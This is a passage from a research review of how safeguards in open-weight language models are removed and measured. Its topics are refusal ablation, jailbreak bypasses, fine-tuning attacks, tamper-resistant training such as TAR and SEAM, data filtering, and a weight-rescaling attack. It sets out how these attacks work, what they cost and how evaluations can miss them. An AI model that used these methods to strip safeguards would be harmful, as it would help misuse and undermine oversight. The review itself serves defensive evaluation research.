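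The Gemma version also lost 9.7 points on MMLU-Pro, so it would exceed TamperBench's 10% limit unless the original had scored above 97%. But its GSM8K score moved by less than a point, judging from the published average. GSM8K was the test most sensitive to ablation in the 2025 study, yet a researcher who relied on it here would have judged a badly damaged model to be intact.

The KL limit may itself explain part of the missing correlation. All 56 models come from a narrow range of KL, and a relationship that is clear over a wide range can disappear in a narrow one, as it did for the compressed models. Yet another measure did correlate with capability loss in these same models. For this measure, the original writes an answer $y$ to a harmless request, and both models then compute how probable each of its tokens was:

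$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\log p_{\text{orig}}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{mod}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the request and the part of the answer before token $t$. Young averaged this measure over the answers to 350 harmless prompts, and the average had a rank correlation of −0.48 with the change in capability. It probably does better because it covers the whole answer, and a damaged model can start an answer normally and still write code that does not run. But the correlation is moderate, so even this measure is a poor substitute for capability tests.

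A limit on divergence can also exclude modified models that work well. Young tested eight refusal-ablated models that other people had published, and four of them refused less than Young's best version of the same original. For Qwen3.8-27B, for example, the published model refused 1.4% of harmful requests and Young's best version refused 14.0%. By the whole-answer measure, these four diverged more from their originals than Young's versions did (0.085 to 0.151 nats per token, against 0.042 to 0.060), but their average capability changed by less than a point. Someone who accepted only the smaller divergences would have underestimated how completely refusal can be removed with little loss of capability.

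For the same eight models, the safeguard test gave different results depending on how refusals were counted. A search for refusal phrases in the full answers counted 22.9% as refusals, while a judge model counted 6.4%. Modified models often comply but keep a disclaimer, which a phrase search can mistake for a refusal. Souly and colleagues found the opposite error with jailbreaks, where a phrase search made attacks look more successful than they were. Nobody has labelled the answers from Young's models by hand, so the judge could also be wrong in some cases.

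### The drop on TruthfulQA

Arditi and colleagues found that TruthfulQA scores fell in five models after refusal ablation, by 1.9% to 6.3% of the original scores, so none would exceed a 10% limit. Each drop is small, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all five would have fallen only about once in 32 times.

Arditi and colleagues note that earlier researchers saw the same drop after fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards. Fine-tuning and ablation change the weights in quite different ways, so the drop is probably related to losing refusal rather than to either technique.

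The modified model may have lost the knowledge that a popular belief is false, or it may have kept that knowledge and become more likely to repeat the belief anyway. The MMLU scores favour the second explanation, since they hardly changed in the same five models. This evidence is indirect, because a model could keep its exam knowledge and still lose the knowledge of which popular beliefs are false. A more direct test would be to ask the modified model to fact-check the same false statements, since marking them as false would show that it had kept the knowledge.

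In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), four models that write out their reasoning before they answer generally scored lower after ablation on competition mathematics (AIME 2025), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini). These tests have little to do with topics that a model might refuse, so changed willingness is a less plausible explanation here, and the lower scores look like a real loss of ability. The researchers suggest that the refusal direction partly overlaps with what the models use for general reasoning. They extracted the direction from the models' written reasoning, while Arditi and colleagues took theirs from the end of the prompt, so the damage may be specific to this version of the edit.

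### Decisions that elicit no refusals

If a test contains anything a model might refuse, removing refusal can change the score directly. Fafuła avoided this by asking models to predict whether a share on the Warsaw Stock Exchange would rise or fall over the coming week, a task that none of them refused. The model played the research director of a fund, read a fixed set of analysts' notes and a debate, and then gave its prediction, its confidence and a one-sentence "confession" about the weakness of its case.

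Fafuła tested Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and a published refusal-ablated version of each. The same maker produced both ablated versions. Each of the four models made five predictions per share per week for 60 shares over 18 weeks, for a total of 21,600 predictions. The two original models made all 10,800 of theirs without refusing.

Three differences appeared in both families:

| Measure | Gemma, original to ablated | Qwen, original to ablated |
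| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of predictions that the price will rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | 3.68 to 2.73 | 3.46 to 1.29 |

The ablated versions also used more concessions such as "although" and "despite". Fafuła had preregistered three predictions, and only the prediction of greater optimism was confirmed. The results on length and vocabulary are exploratory, since Fafuła made no prediction about length and finalized the list of uncertainty words only after the run.

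The ablated version of each model was also more optimistic than the original in the weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. Both versions received the same material, so the market's overall rise during the period does not fully explain the optimism.

Stated confidence, however, fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. If ablation only made models less inhibited, one would expect confidence to rise in both.

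None of the four versions showed any forecasting skill. The ablated Gemma seemed to earn more than its original only because it bet more often on rising prices. For the 20 largest companies, it made 0.57% a week on average when the market rose and lost 0.61% when the market fell, while the original stayed close to zero in both cases.

Fafuła also found two faults unrelated to refusal. An earlier pilot had used different tools to compress the original and the ablated model. In that pilot, ablation seemed to remove doubt and make decisions unstable, with repeated runs on the same input disagreeing in 45% of cases. With uncompressed models, they disagreed in only 5% to 9% of cases, and the ablated Gemma stated slightly less confidence than its original.

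The second fault was an outdated chat template in the published Gemma version. A chat template is the file that turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, and this one put stray brackets and formatting codes around the instructions. Fafuła found the fault by checking the input token by token, then discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original model's template. Anyone who compares published models without checking the input this way may mistake a formatting fault for capability loss.

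The findings come from a single task in Polish, in which the model had only one role. The maker of the ablated versions has not fully disclosed the method, so other changes to the weights could have contributed to the results.

### Whether a change of disposition is a loss of capability

Fafuła argues that the ablated models have a different disposition and are not simply worse. All four versions gave their answers in the required format every time. The two Qwen versions did equally well on the other checks of instruction following, yet they differed from each other in stated confidence and vocabulary more than the two Gemma versions did. The ablated Gemma did worse than the original on one check, with 85% of its answers naming a concrete price or level that would change its conclusion, compared with 95%. Fafuła adds that damage should look like noise, while these shifts were consistent.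 This argument is less convincing because damage can be systematic. For example, an edit that weakened a model's ability to weigh bad news would also make it consistently optimistic.

Accuracy on this task cannot show whether a model lost capability. The market index rose in 12 of the 18 weeks. If every share did the same, and a model switched 12.2% of its predictions from "fall" to "rise" with no new information about the shares, each switch would raise the chance of being right from one third to two thirds, raising expected accuracy by about 4 points. In a market that fell in 12 of 18 weeks, the same switches would lower it by about 4 points. A quality loss function based on accuracy would therefore record a gain or a loss depending on the market, for the same change in the model.

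KL divergence and counts of changed decisions would detect the shift in either market, but they do not show whether the model has lost an ability or only changed its default. One way to check is to test whether instructions can reverse the change. If the ablated model gives balanced predictions when asked to consider the case for a fall, it still has the ability and only its default has changed.

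When judging whether someone has successfully removed a safeguard, I would count a change in the model's disposition as capability loss only if it makes the model worse at something the feared misuse requires.

Otherwise, the removal appears to reduce capability more than it does, and the danger appears smaller than it is. A model's optimism about share prices doesn't hinder someone who wants help writing malicious code. But in an agent that has to plan and check a long series of steps, the same optimism could lead to skipped checks and failed tasks, which would lower the share of tasks the agent completes.

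## Tests of whether harmful answers are correct

In Fafuła's experiment, the market showed within a week whether a prediction was right. Researchers have no comparable way to check answers to most harmful requests. Judging instructions for a weapon takes expertise, and nobody can responsibly try them out. Most studies therefore grade how helpful an answer looks, so a modified model could keep both its test scores and its harmfulness score even if much of its harmful advice were wrong.

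### What the StrongREJECT judge scores

StrongREJECT's judge model first writes a short assessment of what the user wanted, how well the answer meets that request, and any errors in the answer. It then scores the answer for refusal, specificity and convincingness. An answer with no specific information that would help the user counts as a refusal, even if it sounds willing. When a rating is uncertain, the judge's instructions are to "err on the side of giving higher scores".

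None of the three scores measures whether an answer is correct. An error may lower the convincingness rating, but only if the judge detects it. For example, a bread recipe with exact quantities and baking times could get the full score of 1 even if it called for ten times too much salt, as long as the judge did not detect the mistake.

Souly and colleagues chose the two ratings by testing ten candidate features on 15 requests and keeping the ones that best predicted their own grades. The candidates included "comprehensive", "relevant" and "useful", but not "accurate". The judge's close agreement with human raters doesn't show that it can tell whether answers are correct, because those raters were hired labellers who scored how jailbroken each answer was and could easily have missed the same technical errors.

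Detailed rubrics can also miss factual errors. FORTRESS is a set of expert-written hazardous requests, each with a rubric that gives credit for the content an answer contains. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, falsified details in 24 high-scoring answers, and none lost any credit. Counting non-refusals is cruder still, because it doesn't check whether the answers are harmful. One classifier labelled 75% of the non-refusals from Young's refusal-ablated models as harmful, and another labelled 56%.

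### Harmless tasks with known answers

One way around the missing answer key is to make a model refuse harmless questions whose answers are known. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) taught models to refuse school arithmetic, competition mathematics or multiple-choice biology, then bypassed the refusals and graded the answers. They also had each model from before it learned to refuse, so they could measure how much the bypass reduced accuracy. (The compression study by Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues is separate work.)

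They call this cost the jailbreak tax. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's accuracy and $A_{\text{bypass}}$ is the accuracy after the bypass, counting only questions that the model answers, then

$$\text{tax} = \frac{A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{bypass}}}{A_{\text{base}}}$$

This is a relative drop, with the model before the safeguard as the reference model.

The researchers tested eight kinds of bypass on Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion weights and on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Most were prompts, but one was fine-tuning, which they applied to the two smaller Llama models. They taught the models to refuse either by instruction or by training. After training, the 70-billion-weight Llama refused 95.5% of the arithmetic questions.

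Fine-tuning largely preserved accuracy in both biology and arithmetic, but some of the prompt-based methods did not. The worst of them cut the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K by 91%, from 93.9% to about 8%.

Nikolić and colleagues fine-tuned on correct answers to questions in the subject the model had learned to refuse. Someone seeking dangerous knowledge may have no correct answers to train on, and training on wrong ones can make a model less accurate. When Russinovich fine-tuned an undefended modified model on convincing but false answers, the share of critical details it got right fell from 53% to 16%. So the experiment by Nikolić and colleagues shows that fine-tuning can remove a refusal without losing the ability behind it, but not that it always does.

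The study found no clear link between how often a method got past refusal and how accurate the resulting answers were. Methods with similar bypass rates reduced accuracy by very different amounts. A high bypass rate is therefore little evidence that the answers are correct.

The tax also doesn't measure how many answers the attacker gets. Suppose the original model gets 94% of 1,000 questions right. One method gets it to answer 200 of them, 188 correctly, so accuracy is still 94% and the tax is zero. Another method gets it to answer 950, 475 correctly, so accuracy falls to 50% and the tax is 47%. The second method produces many more correct answers, but half of its answers are wrong, and the wrong ones aren't marked. Which method is more useful to the attacker depends on how easily they can check an answer.

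Counting only answered questions can also hide damage. If the model mostly answers the easier questions, the tax will look too small, because the baseline covers every question. The calculation also excludes answers in the wrong format, so a model that has become incoherent on half the questions could still have a low tax.

As with other relative drops, chance limits how high the tax can go. The 70-billion-weight Llama scored 79.2% on the four-option biology questions, so a bypass that reduced it to guessing would have a tax of only 68%, whereas in arithmetic the tax from guessing would be nearly 100%.

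### Whether harmless stand-ins predict harmful tasks

A model that can still do arithmetic after losing its refusals may not be able to give correct hazardous instructions. Nikolić and colleagues partly addressed this by rewording arithmetic questions to trigger a model's existing refusals. A question about adding apples might become one about adding bombs, with the same numbers and answer. As a control, they also reworded the questions to be about harmless but unusual things such as unicorns.

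The control was necessary because strange wording alone can greatly reduce accuracy. The largest Llama model scored 95.1% on the original arithmetic questions but only 52.0% on the unicorn versions. With the unicorn versions as the baseline, bypassing Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals reduced accuracy by up to 26%, so the loss is not limited to refusals that researchers have just taught. But the task is still arithmetic, and it provides little evidence of whether the model knows any hazardous chemistry.

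Later work on jailbreak prompts suggests that results from older models may not apply to newer ones. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with harmless biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, given the most time to reason, lost 7.7%. Accuracy generally fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. By contrast, Nikolić and colleagues had found that the loss was about as large in larger Llama models and did not clearly rise as the mathematics got harder.

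The kind of jailbreak may explain part of the difference. Most jailbreaks in the newer study encode the question, and the weaker models often failed to decode it. Someone who changes the weights can ask the question in plain words, which removes this source of error. The 33.1% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much capability a model loses when its weights are changed.

Zhu and colleagues use harmless questions as a proxy and acknowledge assuming that the loss carries over to harmful ones. They also report a preliminary result that casts doubt on whether single questions are enough. On a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. Small errors may add up over a long task, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

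Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a way to validate safe tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones. Researchers would describe many tasks along the same dimensions and measure how similar they are. They would use a stand-in to predict performance on the dangerous task only after it had predicted performance on similar safe tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in results it had not been fitted to.

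That would be better than picking a stand-in because it seems relevant. But 25% is a low threshold, equivalent to a correlation of only 0.5. The last step is also still an extrapolation, because nobody has measured the dangerous task itself. In TamperBench, scores for biology research skills did not rise and fall with general exam scores, which is a reason for caution.

Nikolić and colleagues suggest a more direct approach, in which developers give researchers access to versions of their models without refusal training. Researchers could then compare these with modified models on harmful tasks whose results they can check reliably, such as cybersecurity tasks.

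### Models that become wrong when refusal is removed

Researchers who use harmless questions as stand-ins assume that damage to harmful answers would also show up in harmless ones. Russinovich, of Microsoft, deliberately built models that break this assumption. During training, the developer simulates refusal ablation and teaches the model to give fluent hazardous answers with a critical detail wrong. Other parts of the training keep the released model's refusals and harmless answers close to the original's. Someone who later ablates refusal gets a model that complies confidently but is often wrong.

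Russinovich tested eight models by ablating refusal in the original and defended versions of each, then giving both versions hazardous chemistry and biology requests that had not been used in training. A judge model, GPT-4.1, checked three to seven critical elements of each answer and scored the weakest. A "fatal flaw" meant the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why.

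| Model | Answers with a fatal flaw, defended | Undefended control | Margin in points | GSM8K at release, original to defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B (did not pass) | 20.2% | 13.6% | 6.6 | 90% to 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50.8% | 13.0% | 37.8 | 88% to 92% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 65.4% | 6.9% | 58.5 | 97.2% to 96.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 89.9% | 18.6% | 71.3 | 93% to 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.6% | 45.2% | 27.4 | 94.2% to 93.6% |
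| gemma-4-31B | 85.7% | 1.8% | 83.9 | 98% to 98% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 61.7% | 6.4% | 55.3 | 93.6% to 93.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.1% | 9.8% | 41.2 | 90% to 93% |

A defended model passed only if at least 40% of its answers after the attack had fatal flaws. The released version also had to keep refusing harmful requests, remain about as helpful on harmless ones, and lose no more than 2 points on GSM8K. Seven models passed, with fatal flaws in 51% to 90% of their answers.

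The increase in flawed answers over the control measures the defence better than the total share of flawed answers does. Without the defence, the modified gpt-oss-20b made fatal errors in 45.2% of its answers, so most of the 72.6% rate with the defence is not due to the training. An undefended model can therefore comply with nearly every request and still be wrong about half the time.

Russinovich then used StrongREJECT's own judge instructions to score the modified models' answers to 50 requests about illegal goods and services, with two answers per request. The last two columns cover only answers that scored at least 0.5.

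| Model | StrongREJECT score, control | StrongREJECT score, defended | Fatal flaws, control | Fatal flaws, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 38% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 18% | 57% |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 2% | 87% |

For Qwen3-14B, the scores are nearly the same, although almost all of the defended model's good-looking answers are fatally flawed. For Qwen3.5-27B, the defended model scores higher. TamperBench measures harmfulness with StrongREJECT and capability with an exam. Neither would detect that the hazardous answers had become unreliable, so TamperBench could count modified models like these as successful removals.

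The models would probably pass the capability limit, but the table gives their GSM8K scores as released, while TamperBench would test them after the attack. Russinovich did test seven of the models after ablation, using harmless questions about laboratory protocols. The defence lowered accuracy by 2.9 points on average, but by 9.8 points for gpt-oss-20b. Most of the models therefore seem to keep their harmless abilities, even in a subject close to the one where they give wrong answers.

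A model can also become much worse at arithmetic and still give hazardous answers with few fatal flaws. In another experiment, Russinovich removed refusal from an undefended Qwen3-14B by further training, and its GSM8K score fell by 24 points from about 93%, a relative drop of 26%. Yet the judge found fatal flaws in only 9% to 12% of its hazardous answers. Even a 20% limit on the relative drop in GSM8K would have led evaluators to exclude this model as too damaged to matter.

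### How far to trust the flaw rates

An answer can avoid fatal flaws and still be incomplete. In one set of answers from the undefended Qwen3-14B, the judge found no fatal flaw in about 80%, but only 15.4% had every critical element right. The second figure is probably too low, because the check compared each answer with a single reference procedure and could mark a valid alternative as wrong. Even so, the share of answers counted as "good" depends heavily on which standard is used.

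A falling flaw rate can also be misleading. When Russinovich fine-tuned the defended and ablated Qwen3-14B on harmless material, the share of fatally flawed answers fell from 83% to 42%, but the share of critical elements the answers got right stayed at about 16%. The model had made wrong details vague or left them out, which removed flaws without making the answers more useful.

The verdicts themselves come from a model, and an expert who checked a sample without seeing those verdicts disagreed with many of them. Leaving out the cases that the expert could not decide, the expert confirmed 85.7% of the judge's fatal verdicts, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers that the judge had passed. If these rates hold for all answers, and $f$ is the share that the judge calls fatally flawed, the corrected share is

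$$0.857f + 0.404(1-f)$$

For Qwen3-14B, this changes the defended model's share from 90% to 81% and the control's from 19% to 49%, which shrinks the margin from 71 points to 32. The margin could be smaller still, because the judge seems to have missed more flaws in undefended answers than in defended ones. Russinovich likewise estimates that the expert's standard would cut the gains roughly in half, though they would remain positive for the passing models that the expert checked. The audit had only one expert and came before Qwen3.8-27B was added. It supports the claim that the defence makes answers worse, but leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

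An attacker can also recover some correct content from the defended models. Russinovich could reconstruct a complete procedure for only a small share of the tested requests on one model, but for more than half on another. An attacker with an outside source of correct information can get further. The flaw rate therefore measures how far an attacker can trust a single answer, not how much knowledge the weights still contain. The defence also works only if the original model stays private, since anyone with a public copy can modify that instead.

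Wrong instructions may be more hazardous than correct ones. In a check of the defended models' answers, 6.9% were potentially more hazardous than the correct procedure, compared with 1.3% of naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

### How the danger changes with model size

Larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in two families, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 to 405 billion weights. They estimate a model's "effective dangerous capability" as

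$$\text{compliance with dangerous requests} \times \text{accuracy on WMDP}$$

The safety gap is the difference in this number between the modified model and the released one. It is high only when the model both complies and has relevant knowledge, unlike the product in *TamperTest*, so it describes what an attacker gains.

On biology, most of the released Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, and their compliance rate multiplied by their WMDP accuracy stayed below 0.05. Modified versions complied with up to 95%. Removing refusal hardly changed WMDP accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. If both complied with 95% of requests, their products would be 0.52 and 0.81. The gap between released and modified versions grows with size mainly because larger models have more knowledge.

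The product understates that growth. Knowledge has doubled from about 30 points above chance to about 60, while the product has risen by only a little more than 50%.

Dombrowski and colleagues note that their estimate relies on harmless questions and would be too high if models were worse at answering dangerous ones. Fool's Gold provides an extreme example. Its defended models kept their WMDP scores, so with refusal removed, their estimated danger would be about the same as that of undefended models that comply equally often, even if most of the defended models' hazardous answers were fatally flawed.

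Multiple-choice accuracy can also miss more ordinary damage. When Dombrowski and colleagues asked fine-tuned Llama models harmless trivia questions, a judge model typically rated their written answers 10 to 30 points lower than the original models' answers, although WMDP accuracy had barely changed. The loss was smaller in the larger models. Picking the right option evidently requires less capability than writing a good answer, and someone misusing a model usually needs the written answer.

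A relative limit on capability loss can also fail a large model that retains far more hazardous knowledge than a small model that passes. If a modified version of the largest Llama fell from 85% to 68% on WMDP, it would lose 20% of its original score and fail a 10% limit. A modified version of the smallest model that stayed at 55% would pass.

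## Safeguards that remove knowledge or damage the model when tampered with

When a safeguard relies on the model lacking certain knowledge, researchers first have to measure how much of the missing skill an attack restores. Some defences are also meant to ruin the model if someone tampers with it, so their designers count capability loss as a success.

### How much recovery counts

Suppose a model scores $A_0$ on a subject before the developer removes it, $A_r$ at release and $A_a$ after an attack. The share of the lost skill that the attack restores is

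$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_a - A_r}{A_0 - A_r}$$

Tamirisa and colleagues found that an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals on hazardous text, reduced this to 31.2%. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it to 64.9% on average, recovering 86% of the lost accuracy. With TAR, the researchers' own method, the attacks raised accuracy only from 28.1% to 35.2%, recovering 17% of the loss.

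Researchers use a threshold to decide whether a model has recovered the lost capability, but they disagree on where to set it. Proud and Fram mostly ask whether an attack restores half of the lost performance. Rosati and colleagues record when accuracy first reaches 60%. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, require the attacked model to match one that never had the safeguard. On the averages above, the RMU model has recovered by the first two standards but not by the third.

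The post-attack figures for RMU and TAR are averages over up to 26 attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR was less resistant to some light forms of fine-tuning, which its average of 35.2% partly obscures.

The limit on how much a developer's safeguard may damage other capabilities matters just as much. On the MMLU subjects unrelated to the removed one, TAR lowered scores by 12.6 points when the target was biology, 11.7 for chemistry and 7.5 for cybersecurity. RMU lowered them by 0.6 to 1.5 points. TAR's losses are relative drops of 11% to 19%, so it would fail the 10% limit that TamperBench places on attackers.

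### Training a model to fail under attack

Peter Henderson and colleagues introduced the self-destructing model in 2022. They looked for weights that could still be fine-tuned for harmless tasks but would get stuck when fine-tuned for harmful ones. Tamirisa and colleagues say the method is for BERT-style models, an older kind of language model that does not write text word by word.

TAR adapts the idea to chat models by simulating the attack during training. In each round, the developer makes a temporary copy of the model, fine-tunes it as an attacker would, and measures how well the safeguard survived. The developer then adjusts the original weights to make the next simulated attack less effective. A second term in the training objective keeps the model's behaviour on harmless text close to what it was.

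The definition of "worse" in that objective matters. The earlier approach tried to maximize the attacker's training loss. Tamirisa and colleagues found that a model could satisfy this by making the loss explode in the first few attack steps, after which the attack quickly recovered. For removed knowledge, they instead trained the attacked copy to be as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually held the attack back at every simulated step.

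After the attacks, accuracy on the removed subjects was between 27.1% and 35.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The main results do not include general capability after an attack, so the low accuracy could reflect either missing knowledge of those subjects or general damage to the model.

TAR was less effective at protecting refusal. The average success rate of jailbreaks after fine-tuning fell from 72.5% to 63.9% in the paper's table (the text gives 61.7%). The released model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3, a relative loss of 22%.

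#### SEAM

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, make post-attack damage an explicit aim. Their method, SEAM, uses gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless ones. After one small attack step of size $\eta$, the loss on harmless text is approximately

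$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions ($g_a \cdot g_b < 0$). Each step towards harmful answers then makes the model worse at harmless text. A further term makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so the attacker needs more steps and damages the model more.

At release, Llama-2-7B with SEAM averaged 50.8% on four capability tests, compared with 51.6% without it, and people could still fine-tune it for harmless tasks about as well as the original. Under the strongest attack, its average fell below 30%, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

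Wang and colleagues call a model compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% and its average capability score exceeds 30%. The second condition favours the attacker because it allows capability to fall from 50.8% to 30%, a relative drop of 41%. This makes the test harder for a defence to pass than one with a 10% limit on capability loss. In the main set of attacks, no modified version of the defended model met both conditions.

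In another experiment, Wang and colleagues built the defence with seven categories of harmful content and attacked it with the remaining ones. After the gentlest attack, one version's harmfulness was 11.7% and its capability was 49.7%, so it was compromised by the paper's own rule, though only slightly. The undefended model's harmfulness reached 27.1% in the same test and almost 80% under stronger attacks.

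In a test that mixed harmful examples into harmless data, the defended model's harmfulness reached 9.5%, just under the limit, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. The paper describes a graceful loss of utility as the share of harmful data grows, but the capability scores hardly changed and ended at 50.8%, so the defence worked in this test without destroying the model.

Self-destruction also does not stop an attacker from trying again. Wang and colleagues report that a collapsed model is extremely hard to restore, but an attacker can go back to the released weights and try a gentler attack. The main question is whether any attack produces a model that is both harmful and capable, and the researchers leave attacks designed to preserve capability mostly to future work.

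Other recent designs train for different kinds of failure. According to Wang and colleagues, CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to produce a fixed token, while SDD lowers the chance that harmful fine-tuning yields high-quality answers. *Token Buncher* applies the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an attacker rewards the model's answers instead of supplying them. The attacks used to test SEAM all supplied the answers, so its results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

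### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also try to keep the model from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. A first filter searched documents for terms associated with hazardous biology. One version of the safeguard removed every document with enough of these terms, which amounted to 8.4% of the main training documents. For the last stage of training, a weaker version used a trained classifier to recheck the flagged documents and restored some of them.

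The researchers found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common-sense reasoning or reading. The safeguard harms the model's other capabilities much less than TAR does, but the developer has to choose it before paying for training.

Measuring the missing knowledge was difficult because always picking the longest answer to the WMDP biology questions gives 46% accuracy, and the unfiltered model reached only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also built a second test that scores the probability of each answer separately, without showing the model the options. The filtered models scored at the level of guessing on that test.

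The attack fine-tuned each model for up to 10,000 updates on 305 million tokens of scientific text related to biological threats. The plotted accuracy at each point in training is the average of four such attacks. The filtered models resisted for more than ten times as long as models with existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged but quickly undid one of the safeguards added after training.

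O'Brien and colleagues present their models as resistant up to the attack budget, the largest amount of tampering they tried. Maiwald and colleagues read the same experiment as an upper limit on the cost of recovery, which they put below $100. They assume that the reported 17 hours on two processors covered all four attacks, which gives about $50 per attack. The original wording could also mean that each attack took 17 hours. One attack would then cost about $170 at the same price, which is still cheap.

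A model that lacks knowledge may still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's processing of such text prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can find the right passage may not need the model much.

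In another experiment, they trained filtered models on deliberately false documents about biological threats. They expected the models' test scores to fall, but the scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models more attuned to biology and better at exploiting shortcuts in the tests. An attack could likewise raise scores past a recovery threshold without restoring the missing knowledge.

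### Rescaling the filtered model

In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues challenged the Deep Ignorance result using the rescaling of attention weights described earlier, which changes how a model responds to training without changing its answers. They fine-tuned both the strongly filtered model and the unfiltered one on 1,173 WMDP biology questions and kept another 100 for testing. Each run made 293 updates, enough to see almost every training question once.

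| Model | Updates to first reach 60% on training questions (median) | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

On the training questions, rescaling raised the filtered model's score from 58.5% to 69.3%, level with the unfiltered model. Rescaling also made the unfiltered model look more resistant than the filtered one, although nothing had been removed from the unfiltered model. In the paper's introduction, Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier tamper resistance was only an artefact of how the weights were scaled. They later limit this conclusion to the runs and budget they used, which fits the evidence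 better.

Accuracy on the held-out questions is more informative, because a model can memorise the questions it trains on. Rescaling closed 8.7 points (59%) of the 14.7-point gap between the filtered and unfiltered models on the held-out questions. The remaining 6 points amount to six questions, too few to establish whether a gap remains.

The experiment used three seeds, which varied only the order of the training questions. Across seeds, the filtered model's accuracy on the training questions had a standard deviation of 5.0 points before rescaling and 4.4 after. If we treat the runs as independent, chance would produce a 10.8-point change in either direction about 8% of the time. The researchers measured accuracy only every 25 updates, so the filtered model's improvement from 150 to 125 updates is a single measurement interval. The unfiltered model's slowdown is clearer, since all three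 runs took at least 225 updates.

The table lacks a fifth condition, the unfiltered model with rescaling. Rosati and colleagues rescaled only the filtered model to make it learn faster. If a claim of tamper resistance has to hold for the fastest attack, the comparison should use the fastest filtered model and the fastest unfiltered one. If rescaling also makes the unfiltered model learn faster, some of filtering's advantage could return.

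The two studies also used different attacks and tests. O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific text for up to 10,000 updates and removed questions with obvious shortcuts. Rosati and colleagues trained on the quiz questions themselves and kept the easy ones. Their filtered model scored 45.3% on held-out questions, about the same as always choosing the longest answer, so it may have learned more about the quiz than about biology. The result still shows that a comparison at one scale and one budget cannot establish how much protection filtering gives, but it leaves open how the two models would compare after a longer attack.

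In a smaller experiment, the same researchers removed two news categories from a tiny language model and counted the updates it needed to relearn them. Rescaling cut the number from 280 to 25. Both figures come from a single seed, but the difference is much larger than in the experiment on the filtered model.

### Filtering in protein models

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering in protein models, which learn by predicting hidden parts of protein sequences. Their uses include estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the data.

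Filtering selectively weakened performance on viral proteins. For non-viral proteins, larger models were better at predicting the effects of mutations whether or not the data had been filtered. For viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the same increase in size. In the largest model, however, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5% of the measured loss in predicting viral sequences, so the average is weak evidence of how filtering affected other viral families.

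The recovery threshold here is the score of an unfiltered model of the same size. This works better than a fixed percentage because it separates what filtering removed from what the model would never have learned. Fine-tuning on the excluded proteins brought models of every size to this threshold. For the largest, matching the unfiltered model at predicting viral sequences cost between $47 and $79 in computing time and took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the amount used in the original training.

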